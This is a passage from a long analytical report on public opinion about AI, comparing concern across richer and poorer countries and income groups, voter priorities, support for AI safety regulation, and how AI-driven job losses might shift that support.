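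All of these polls are American, and the relationship between income and concern could differ elsewhere. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, so those who lose work to AI may also lose their coverage. Low-paid workers have less to fear from AI in a country with public health care and generous unemployment benefits, so the gap in expected harm between rich and poor might be narrower there.

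## Concern about AI in richer and poorer countries

Worldwide surveys seem to reverse the American pattern. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large international surveys, Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic. The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* compares an earlier Ipsos survey with GDP per head, adjusted for local prices. In every country below about $36,000, roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile, people on balance expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. Americans, Swiss, Dutch and Norwegians were among the most cautious, though Singapore is both rich and optimistic.

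People in rich countries appear more worried about AI than people in poor countries. Within the United States, however, richer people expect less harm from AI than poorer people do and are, if anything, less afraid that it will end humanity.

### How strong the pattern is

Surveys that reach people offline show a much weaker link between national wealth and concern about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew Research Center's surveys of about 33,000 people in 25 countries. Pew interviewed people face to face in most of the poorer countries and mainly by telephone in the richer ones. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows nine of the countries, from richest to poorest.

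| Country | More concerned | More excited | No answer | Heard a lot about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 2% | 47% | 44% |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 1% | 51% | 70% |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 1% | 21% | 55% |
| Greece | 47% | 10% | 4% | 34% | 22% |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 5% | 22% | 36% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 14% | 5% | 18% | 74% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 26% | 14% | 89% |
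| Kenya | 31% | 17% | 9% | 12% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | 20% | 17% | 46% |

In the 16 high-income countries, the share who were more concerned than excited averaged about 5 points higher than in the nine middle-income ones. Part of this small gap comes from people who gave no answer, who are much more common in India and Nigeria than in the United States. Leaving them out cuts the gap to about 2 points. The share who were more excited than concerned averaged 16% in both groups. Concern differs far more between countries with similar incomes, such as the United States and South Korea or Brazil and India, than between the two income groups.

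In 2021, by contrast, people in poorer countries were more likely to expect harm from AI. That year's World Risk Poll described AI as machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own, and asked whether it would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that 57% of Kenyans and 62% of Tanzanians expected mostly harm, compared with 34% of Americans, 20% of Germans and 13% of Japanese. The Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* puts the figure at 35% for low-income countries and 34% for lower-middle-income ones, against 28% worldwide. The Foundation takes this as a sign that financial security affects attitudes to AI, but its evidence on AI compares whole countries and regions, which also differ in schooling, internet access and religion.

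The ranking of regions also changed between rounds. Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI finds new Oxford study* found that North Americans and Latin Americans were the most sceptical about AI's benefits in the 2019 round of the same poll. In 2021, East Africans were the most sceptical.

American concern jumped within months of ChatGPT's release, which came between the World Risk Poll and Pew's surveys. If other rich countries reacted similarly, that would help explain why Americans looked calmer than Kenyans in 2021 and more concerned in 2025. The surveys also asked different questions, which may matter as much. A Kenyan could expect thinking robots to harm her country and still feel no more concerned than excited about the AI on her phone.

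### Why rich people can worry less in more worried countries

Within a country, richer people can be less worried about AI than poorer people, even if worry is more common in richer countries. Robinson's census figures showed a similar reversal for literacy. Suppose that in a poor country 34% of the poorer half and 26% of the richer half are worried about AI, and that in a rich country the figures are 54% and 46%. The richer half is less worried in both countries, but 50% of people in the rich country are worried overall, compared with 30% in the poor country.

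A lawyer in Manchester may feel safer than a cleaner there because she has savings and uses AI to draft her letters. But both hear the same news, live in the same slow-growing economy and have the same government. If these things make the British gloomy, they will lower both workers' opinions of AI.

The pattern within countries also appears outside the United States. Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI in about half of the 25 countries. In many countries, people who used the internet almost constantly were less likely to be mainly concerned. Education is not the same as material security, but the result makes it less likely that the American gap comes only from something specific to the United States, such as health insurance tied to jobs.

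### Who answers the surveys

Differences in concern within countries can also make comparisons between them misleading. Ipsos interviews people online, and in countries such as Indonesia and South Africa its respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the population. If such people are less worried than their neighbours, an online survey will understate concern in poorer countries. It will be more accurate in rich countries, where nearly everyone is online.

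The World Risk Poll gives a rough idea of how large this error could be. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help and 26% expected it to mostly harm. Among people without access, 28% expected help and 32% harm. In low-income countries, only 22% of people had used the internet in the past month. If people in such a country answered as these two groups did, an online survey would put optimists 18 points ahead, while a survey of the whole population would put them about 1 point ahead. This probably overstates the error, because the worldwide group with internet access includes many people in China and other countries where people are optimistic for other reasons.

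Stanford HAI describes Indonesia's region as the most optimistic about AI, but in Pew's face-to-face interviews, Indonesians were close to the 25-country medians of 34% more concerned than excited and 16% more excited than concerned. The surveys asked different questions, so sampling may not fully explain the difference in results.

Even when surveys reach people offline, many of them have no opinion to report. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed the latest World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Among those who chose an answer, 57% thought it was good. But 17% of the sample did not choose, mostly because they had not heard of AI. The survey recorded nobody in Morocco or Singapore as not having heard of it, which may reflect how interviewers asked the question more than what people knew.

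Such gaps may help explain conflicting findings about religion. In the World Risk Poll, people who said religion was important in their daily lives were less likely to expect AI to mostly help (32% against 48%). Flanders and Nungsari, however, found the most favourable average opinion in a group of religious and traditional countries. Excluding people who hadn't heard of AI could have raised that average. Religious countries may also be more optimistic overall, even if religious people are less optimistic than others in the same country.

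### Growth, trust, age and news

People in poorer countries may expect more from AI because they have more to gain from growth. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that excitement about AI was highest in countries where people were most hopeful about its economic effects. A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, described by the Economics Observatory, found that those in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic impact. The study suggests that AI can make up for missing skills in poorer countries but threatens the office jobs that many people have in richer ones.

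This explanation is hard to test because researchers have used it to explain both the fear of poorer countries in 2021 and their hope in 2025. When poorer countries looked warier in 2021, Lloyd's Register Foundation suggested that countries leading in AI would share in the wealth it creates, while late adopters would only be customers. This fits Japan and South Korea, but not the United States, which led the field and was almost evenly divided.

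People can be optimistic about AI's economic gains and still worry about their jobs. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four countries, found that only 14% of Britons expected those gains to benefit ordinary citizens. Indians were more optimistic, but 27% named automation as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade.

Trust in government explains some of the differences between countries but almost none of the gap between rich and poor ones. Pew's published percentages give a correlation of about −0.5 between trust in one's own country to regulate AI and being mainly concerned, so trust could account for about a quarter of the variation between countries. But trust averaged 54% in the high-income countries and 56% in the middle-income ones. Japan is an exception to the correlation, with low trust and low concern. It is also unclear whether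 low trust causes concern, because people who already like AI may assume that someone has it under control. In Greece, 51% of mainly excited respondents trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 16% of mainly concerned ones. Pew asked about governments and the EU, so its data don't cover trust in AI companies.

Distrust of institutions can even make AI more attractive. Flanders and Nungsari distinguish people who welcome AI because they trust institutions to control it from people who welcome it because they think machines would do better than corrupt officials. Researchers can't distinguish these groups using World Values Survey data. The best predictor of a favourable view of AI was a belief that science and technology make the world better, which ranked among the leading predictors in all 24 countries.

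Age may account for several points of the gap in concern between richer and poorer countries. Poorer countries have younger populations, and older people were more concerned in most of the countries Pew surveyed. Among the 19 countries with a clear age gap, the median gap between people aged 50 and over and those under 35 was 17 points. If people over 50 were half of adults in an ageing country and a quarter in a young one, and under-35s made up the difference, age alone would make concern about 4 points higher in the ageing country. That is nearly the whole difference between Pew's high-income and middle-income countries. However, Pew found no clear age gap in India, Indonesia, Kenya or Nigeria, so having a young population can't be the main reason for the answers there. Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world, yet people there are less concerned than in most of the countries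 surveyed.

People in richer countries have also heard more about AI. Poushter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between GDP per head and the share of people who had heard or read a lot about it. This does not show that people in richer countries worry more about AI. Pew's percentages give a correlation of only about 0.36 between awareness and concern across the 25 countries, which could be due to chance with so few of them. Within many countries, people who had heard a lot were more excited than those who had heard less. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

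The content of AI news could matter more than the amount people see. About half of adults in Japan, France, Germany and the United States had heard a lot about AI, but Americans were among the most concerned, while concern in the other three countries was near or below the median. American coverage might be more alarming, or Americans might distrust their leaders more. None of these surveys measured the tone of the news, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

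### Everyday harms and catastrophe

Nearly all of these comparisons concern everyday effects. Pew asked about AI in daily life, and Ipsos measured excitement about products and services that use it. The World Risk Poll asked about thinking robots, which sound more dangerous, but a respondent who expected them to "mostly harm" people in her country may have been thinking of factory jobs. The World Values Survey asked about humanity as a whole without mentioning extinction. In YouGov's American poll, concern about extinction followed a different pattern across income groups than concern about nearer harms, so a country's worry about AI in daily life is a poor guide to how much its people fear a catastrophe.

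The most direct evidence about concern over catastrophe comes from AI users. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the company's Claude model interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025, asking how AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Of these users, 6.7% raised what Anthropic classed as existential risk, such as AI becoming uncontrollable or causing extinction. Unreliable answers were raised by 27%, and jobs and the economy by 22%. People in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Latin America raised most concerns less often, and their worries leaned towards unreliability and jobs and away from abstract problems such as existential risk.

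The simple claim about security predicts this pattern, but the pattern only weakly supports it. Users in poorer regions raised fewer worries of any kind. In Sub-Saharan Africa 18% had none, compared with 8% in North America. The question was also open-ended, so the answers show what came to mind, which reflects people's priorities more than their level of concern. An engineer in Lagos who mentioned only wrong answers might still have said she was very concerned about extinction if the interviewer had asked.

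Differences in personal income are also an unlikely explanation. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that early users of AI in low-income countries are wealthier people. Some of Anthropic's interviewees were poor, including a Nigerian entrepreneur who described living hand to mouth with no savings. But if most were comfortable by local standards, money worries can't easily explain why they brought up extinction less often than Americans did. They may have heard less about the risk of extinction from AI, since much of the public debate about it has taken place in the United States and Britain.

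Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI far more often than they have asked people in poorer countries. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes the Global South as "starkly underrepresented" in surveys about AI generally and warns against applying Western results to other regions. A better test would ask the same extinction question in countries such as Kenya, Brazil and Germany, include people without internet access, and report the answers by household income within each country.

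## From concern to priority and policy support

In Jain's poll of registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, so only about 2% did both. About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore named AI, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Because of rounding, the 7% figure could be anywhere between about 4% and 11%. Even so, thinking extinction likely seems to have little effect on whether people make AI a voting issue.

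### Where AI ranks for voters

AI's rank depends heavily on how many issues people can name. In July, Pew Research Center asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named the economy, the top answer, and fewer than 4% named AI. In October, AP-NORC found that 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). But 85% counted the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. These five shares add up to 337%, so the average person picked more than three issues. Many people include AI when they can name everything that matters to them and leave it out when they have to choose,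 which probably explains the gap between the polls better than a tenfold rise in concern from July to October.

The economy also ranked first in other polls that autumn. In Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported on election day that about 4 in 10 voters considered the economy the country's most important issue.

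Many people who pick AI from a list of dangers would not have thought of it themselves. In *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), 1,452 British adults listed the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons and 37% for pandemics. When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023, 17% picked AI. Elsey and Moss's better-educated respondents were more likely to mention nuclear weapons but no more likely to mention AI. This suggests that better-off people do not think of AI more readily, but the evidence is weak because education is only a rough guide to material security.

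Poorer voters could rank AI lower than richer ones even if both groups worry about it equally. Suppose voters name their top two issues, and 75% of poorer voters and 55% of richer ones choose both from prices, jobs and health care. If 15% of the remaining voters in each group name AI, it is in the top two for about 4% of poorer voters and 7% of richer ones. A poll as large as Jain's, with perhaps 1,000 people in each group, could just about detect that gap. There is little evidence on this, partly because pollsters writing about election issues focus on party. For example, Hartig and Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, both emphasise the differences between Republicans and Democrats.

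Voters may also rank an issue low because they see no difference between the parties on it. In Pew's July poll, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI, by far the highest figure for any of the 12 issues listed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll in which 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. A machinist who wants strict safety rules but thinks neither party would pass them has little reason to base his vote on AI, so he would look indifferent when asked about his top issues.

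Politicians may draw that conclusion too. In April 2026, 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for inflation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that when the public gives an issue low priority, policy depends mainly on politicians and institutions. AI companies and their lobbyists would then have more influence over safety laws than the large majorities who support those laws.

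### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities has asked people directly why they don't make AI a priority. It used the 2023 statement, signed by the heads of several AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked 1,101 new respondents for their view and their reasons, and *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

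The most common objection, in 36% of the comments, was that other problems matter more. In 23%, people denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 22% they described AI as not yet a threat. Smaller groups thought that people would always control AI (9%) or pointed to its benefits (9%). Half of the objectors said that other problems matter more, that AI is not yet a threat, or both (8%). Many of them ranked the danger below others or put it off, which is different from thinking it impossible.

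If money worries had pushed AI down people's lists, some objectors should have mentioned rent, wages or prices. The problems they named were mostly climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. This is modest evidence against the idea that scarcity explains the low priority of AI risk. The statement mentions pandemics and nuclear war, which invites people to compare AI with them. The respondents were also volunteers from an online research platform, and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger. Younger objectors cited other priorities more often than older ones (43% against 28%), probably because many had climate change in mind. Rethink Priorities adds that people may not know the real reasons for their own opinions, so someone who hasn't thought about AI because he is in debt might still write that nuclear war is more serious.

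### Do worries about AI compete?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing. Their argument would be reasonable if people had only a fixed amount of worry about AI, as the finite pool of worry hypothesis implies. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some saw headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some read about AI's benefits.

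The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. They remained much more worried about harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, and it fits the finding by Sisco and colleagues that the pandemic reduced attention to climate change more clearly than it reduced worry about it.

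Hoes and Gilardi asked whether fear of extinction crowds out fear for jobs. The reverse question, whether fear for jobs crowds out fear of extinction, matters more for understanding the effects of economic insecurity. Headlines are a poor way to study it, because someone who has just lost her job may think about little else for months, while the effect of a headline may fade the same day.

To compare these worries, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to choose between 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, so they saw each message about three times. A message scored well if people chose it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

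Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, while those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method prevents people from calling everything important, but it measures only relative strength, so some messages would have come last even if all 18 had persuaded everybody. Results for a theme also depend on how well its three messages were written. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made the speaker doubt reality, scored so badly that it pulled down its theme's average.

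The researchers also had a stake in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their two co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign petitions or contact politicians, and they recommend that advocates talk about jobs and children. They take extinction seriously and would like governments to prevent it, so they are not trying to play it down. But they chose the messages and themes, and a test by researchers with no campaign to run would be more convincing.

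Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about jobs did well because inflation and living costs made the threat feel personal. If so, poorer and less secure people should have preferred these messages most. Their earlier survey, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, found that lower income groups were more concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The message test's results by age fit this explanation less well. People aged 65 and over, especially those with adult children, responded most strongly to the jobs and children themes, although most people of that age have retired. They may have been worried about their children's jobs and their grandchildren's use of chatbots.

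In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected their own risk of losing work with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. A graphic designer who fears losing her clients may take a course in AI tools and never write to her representative. If this is common, job insecurity caused by AI would not automatically lead people to demand laws about AI.

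Job losses aren't the top concern in every comparison either. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

### Support for rules at different incomes

Support for regulating AI is broad and hardly varies with income. The table shows answers by household income from Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll.

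| Answer | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74% | 74% | 77% | 75% |
| Government is doing enough | 11% | 17% | 12% | 16% |
| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | 76% | 79% | 82% | 74% |
| Ban AI-generated images and audio in political ads | 37% | 39% | 41% | 34% |
| Require disclosure of them | 39% | 52% | 51% | 53% |
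| No federal regulation of them | 15% | 8% | 7% | 10% |

The poorest and richest groups differed by only one point on whether the government does enough. If the poorest group had about 400 people and the richest about 150, the margin of error on this gap is about 10 points, so a modest difference is still possible. Among people who gave an opinion, 87% of the poorest group and 82% of the richest thought the government was doing too little. Views differed far more by party, with 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans saying it was doing too little, and somewhat by education, with 80% of graduates and 71% of other adults saying so.

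Political advertising was the only issue on which the poorest group clearly wanted fewer rules than the others. In the poorest group, 76% favoured a ban or disclosure, compared with 91% or 92% in the two middle groups and 87% in the richest. Part of the gap arises because people in the poorest group were again more likely to be unsure. Excluding unsure people, the figures are 84% for the poorest group and 90% to 93% for the others. Since people may see campaign adverts as a question of free speech, this result is a poor guide to what they want done about catastrophic risk.

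In both these answers and the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, people's views on regulating AI depended little on whether they expected to gain from it. Quinnipiac's richest group was far more optimistic than its poorest about AI's effect on daily life, yet about the same share of each group wanted more regulation. Richer people were somewhat more in favour of regulation in the 2021 survey, but Quinnipiac found no such pattern. The difference could be due to the rise of ChatGPT and five years of news about AI, or to the surveys' different wording.

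Quinnipiac's March question covers every kind of AI regulation, from deepfakes to hiring software. Its September poll asked specifically about guardrails and safety standards. In that poll, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI systems, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, while 9% opposed them. Even without figures by income, a majority this large limits how much income groups can differ. If every adult in the richer two-thirds of the country had supported the standards, 58% of the poorest third would still have had to support them to reach 86% overall. So unless the sample was badly off, a majority of poorer Americans must have supported the standards.

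Support from a large majority can still be shallow. Someone who has never thought about AI laws can agree to safety standards in a few seconds in a phone poll, and may change her mind once an opponent explains the drawbacks. Many supporters also doubt that the government could do the job. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. A voter who wants rules but expects officials to botch them may not be willing to give up much for them.

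### When safety has a price

Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% thought AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% thought they should slow down. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults at about the same time, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Labow, Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes differences by party and age but not by income. Democrats (76%) were much more likely than Republicans (54%) to think AI was developing too fast. The nearest question with answers by income, a weak substitute, is from Quinnipiac's March poll, in which 48% of the poorest group and 49% of the richest thought AI was moving faster than people had expected.

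Slower development is the only drawback mentioned in Quinnipiac's question about standards, and people who expect little from AI, as poorer Americans more often do, may not see it as one. A home carer who expects nothing good from AI would see no loss in a delay, while a consultant who uses it to do a day's work in an hour would be giving something up. If slower development is the only drawback, less secure people should be at least as willing to accept safety rules as secure people.

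Higher bills should have the opposite effect. A safety law that cost every household $20 a month would take 0.8% of a $30,000 income and 0.1% of a $200,000 income. Evidence on willingness to pay for the environment suggests that poorer Americans should be less willing to accept such a law, even if they feared a catastrophe as much as richer people did. A pollster could test both predictions by asking a random half of a sample about the $20 monthly cost and the other half about a one-year delay to new AI products. Comparing the gap in support between poorer and richer people across the two halves would take a large sample. With 300 poorer and 200 richer people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between the gaps would be about 13 percentage points before weighting.

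Losing ground to China is the drawback of slowing AI that politicians mention most, and President Trump has resisted a slowdown for that reason. The public seems less worried about it. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. So at least three in ten Americans must rate human control highly but not competition with China. But AP-NORC asked about each goal separately, and someone who rates both highly may choose either one when they conflict. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to competition and economic growth.

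According to Gizmodo, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked people to choose whether the federal government should help American workers who lose their jobs to AI or give technology companies incentives to outcompete the rest of the world. Gizmodo took the answers as a sign that few people still expect the industry's gains to trickle down to them. Because the choice was between helping workers and outcompeting other countries, the answers are better evidence of solidarity and fear of unemployment than of what people would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

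Money worries can also turn people against AI projects directly. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Economic considerations also mattered to supporters, 77% of whom cited job creation. By September, opposition had risen to 72%. In Gallup's October poll, 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, according to EconoTimes.

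## What economic disruption may do to support for AI safety policy

People who oppose a data centre because it would raise their electricity bills may be no more worried about extinction than before, but they want less AI near them. Job losses could have a similar effect on far more people. People did not generally blame the 2008 recession on climate change, so worry about money could compete with worry about the climate. If AI puts people out of work, the same technology would cause both their money worries and the more distant risk of extinction, so one worry might strengthen the other.

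An AI downturn could also differ from an ordinary recession because output might keep growing while jobs disappear. A government would then have more money to help the unemployed than it had in 2009. In the recessions researchers have studied, output and jobs fell together, so those results may be a poor guide to what voters would be willing to pay for.

### Two predictions

Suppose a paralegal learns that her firm won't replace colleagues who leave, because software now drafts the contracts. Under the crowding-out prediction, she would think mostly about her mortgage. She may stay as concerned about an AI catastrophe as before, as Britons did about climate change during the pandemic, but she would rank jobs and prices above AI safety and oppose safety laws that would raise her bills.

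The backlash prediction is that people hurt by economic disruption from AI will turn against the technology and the companies that sell it. They would more readily believe that these companies are also reckless about bigger dangers, and so would worry more about catastrophe. AI would become a higher political priority for them, and they would support laws to restrain it, including laws against catastrophic risks.

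Both predictions imply that she will resist higher household bills, since anger at AI companies doesn't make a bill easier to pay. Only the backlash prediction gives her a reason to welcome slower development. The predictions also differ on where AI will rank among her top issues, but an ordinary poll could not settle that, because if more voters name AI after a wave of layoffs, many of them will be thinking of the layoffs rather than catastrophic risk.

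Much may depend on whom people blame. Let s be the share of adults whom a downturn makes less secure, and b the share of those people who blame AI. Suppose that support for slowing AI rises by x points among those who blame it and falls by y points among those who don't. The change in national support is then

ΔS = s·[b·x − (1 − b)·y]

which is positive if b is above y/(x + y). In an invented example where x is 20 and y is 5, support rises if more than a fifth of the newly insecure blame AI. If a tenth of adults become less secure and half of them blame AI, national support rises by 0.1 × (10 − 2.5), or 0.75 points. Even a severe shock would hardly change the national figure through the people it hits directly. A large change would have to come from people who still have jobs and hear about the layoffs, as most of the fall in belief in global warming did after 2008.

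Americans have not always blamed technology for lost jobs. Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which she told people about the threat of automation. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people still opposed immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the bigger risk to jobs. If that still holds, voters could respond to an AI-caused downturn by demanding tariffs. But Zhang ran these experiments before the release of ChatGPT, and people find it easier to blame a technology they have used.

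### Who fears for their job

In June 2026, 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share expecting fewer jobs was almost the same in Quinnipiac University's March poll.

Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. In the March poll, 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. The table shows answers about jobs by household income.

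| Answer | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to reduce job opportunities (all adults) | 72% | 76% | 71% | 63% |
| Very concerned about own job (workers) | 14% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about own job (workers) | 30% | 32% | 31% | 21% |
| Use AI at work (workers) | 11% | 27% | 41% | 62% |

Strong concern about one's own job falls steadily as income rises. If the lowest income band included about 150 workers and the highest about 110, the margin of error on the 8-point gap between them would be about 7 points before weighting, so the gap is uncertain. When the answer "somewhat concerned" is included, the three lower bands are level and only the highest differs. White-collar workers (32%) were more likely than blue-collar workers (22%) to be concerned at all, which fits AI's ability to write and calculate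 but not yet to do manual work such as roof repair.

Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* reports a larger online survey, run in October and November 2025 by the polling firm HarrisX and Merit America, a job-skills non-profit. Of the 3,048 workers surveyed, all earning less than $50,000 a year, 49% thought they could lose their jobs to AI, and 56% thought they might have to change jobs because of it. These figures are higher than Quinnipiac's partly because workers can think they might lose their jobs without being concerned about it.

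While 71% of people expect AI to reduce jobs, only 30% of workers worry about their own, which favours the backlash prediction over crowding out. Crowding out depends on people worrying about their own money, and most Americans don't yet blame AI for such worries. Backlash doesn't require them. A retired teacher can turn against AI because she expects it to take young people's jobs, even if she isn't worried about her pension.

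### How far AI has cut jobs

Employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the United States between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total. This was 160% more than a year earlier. HRD's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) takes these figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In November employers named AI for 20,992 cuts, up from 1,265 in October, and for the first time many of these employers were insurers and makers of consumer products.

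The cuts that employers linked to AI this year are small next to the whole labour market, equal to about one worker in 1,200. About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November and the unemployment rate was 4.0%, which implies a labour force of about 172 million. Total announced cuts fell by 41% (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Not every announced cut becomes a lost job, and Challenger counts the reasons employers give without verifying them. A company with poor sales may prefer to tell its shareholders that it is automating.

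*What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment in November 2026 was below the 4.5% of a year earlier. But the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of over 90,000. Hourly pay had risen 3.0% in a year and prices nearly 4%. This fall in real pay may currently do more than AI layoffs to make Americans feel insecure, and it gives them no particular reason to blame AI.

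The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives the researchers' updated figure, a relative decline of 19% by June 2026. In absolute terms, young workers' employment fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest.

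Other economists find little or no effect of AI on employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

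Remote work may explain some of the decline for young workers, but the evidence is mixed. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher where jobs could be done from home. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which the apparent effect of AI weakens considerably in some settings after allowing for remote work. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found the same decline after excluding occupations that people can do remotely.

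*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) may help reconcile these findings. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among young workers. Unemployed people in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, but those with jobs are not leaving or losing them any faster. Some young people who can't get into exposed occupations presumably find other work, which would keep overall graduate unemployment steady.

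Slow hiring is harder to blame on AI than a layoff. A clerk whose employer announces that software will do her work knows why she lost her job, but a graduate who hears nothing from eighty employers can't tell whether the cause is software, weak demand or competition from remote applicants. AI could therefore do a lot of damage before many of the people it harms turn against it.

### What people want when they fear automation

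Most experiments that tell people about automation barely change what they want from the government. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) reports that Zhang's warnings did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a more alarming message that she and Anil Menon tested later. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into groups. They told each group except the control that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions by a certain year, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no date.

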